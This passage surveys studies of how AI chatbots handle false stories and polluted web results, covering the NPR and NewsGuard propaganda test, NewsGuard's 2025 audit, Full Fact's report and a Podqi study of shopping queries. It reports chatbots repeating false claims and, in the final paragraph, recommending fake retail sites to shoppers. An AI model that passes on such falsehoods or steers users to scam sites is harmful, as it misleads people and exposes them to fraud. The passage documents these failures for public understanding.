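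State propaganda had less success in one test. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. Every chatbot corrected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. On average, chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse but still challenged the false stories in most cases.

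An earlier NewsGuard audit, from August 2025, was less encouraging. According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, ten chatbots repeated false news claims in 35 percent of their answers. They had declined to answer 31 percent of the questions a year earlier, but by 2025 they had web search and declined none. The two results can't be read as a trend because both the questions and the scoring changed.

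Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several chatbots had repeated false claims about wars, the royal family and AI-generated images. Some did so even after Full Fact had published its corrections, so putting a correction on the web doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find or use it.

These tests used stories the researchers already knew were false, so they can't show how often an ordinary question leads to polluted results. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study that comes closer, in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 real brands. Risky sites, such as fake copies of a retailer's shop, appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57 percent recommended it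 as a place to shop, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent warned the shopper against it.
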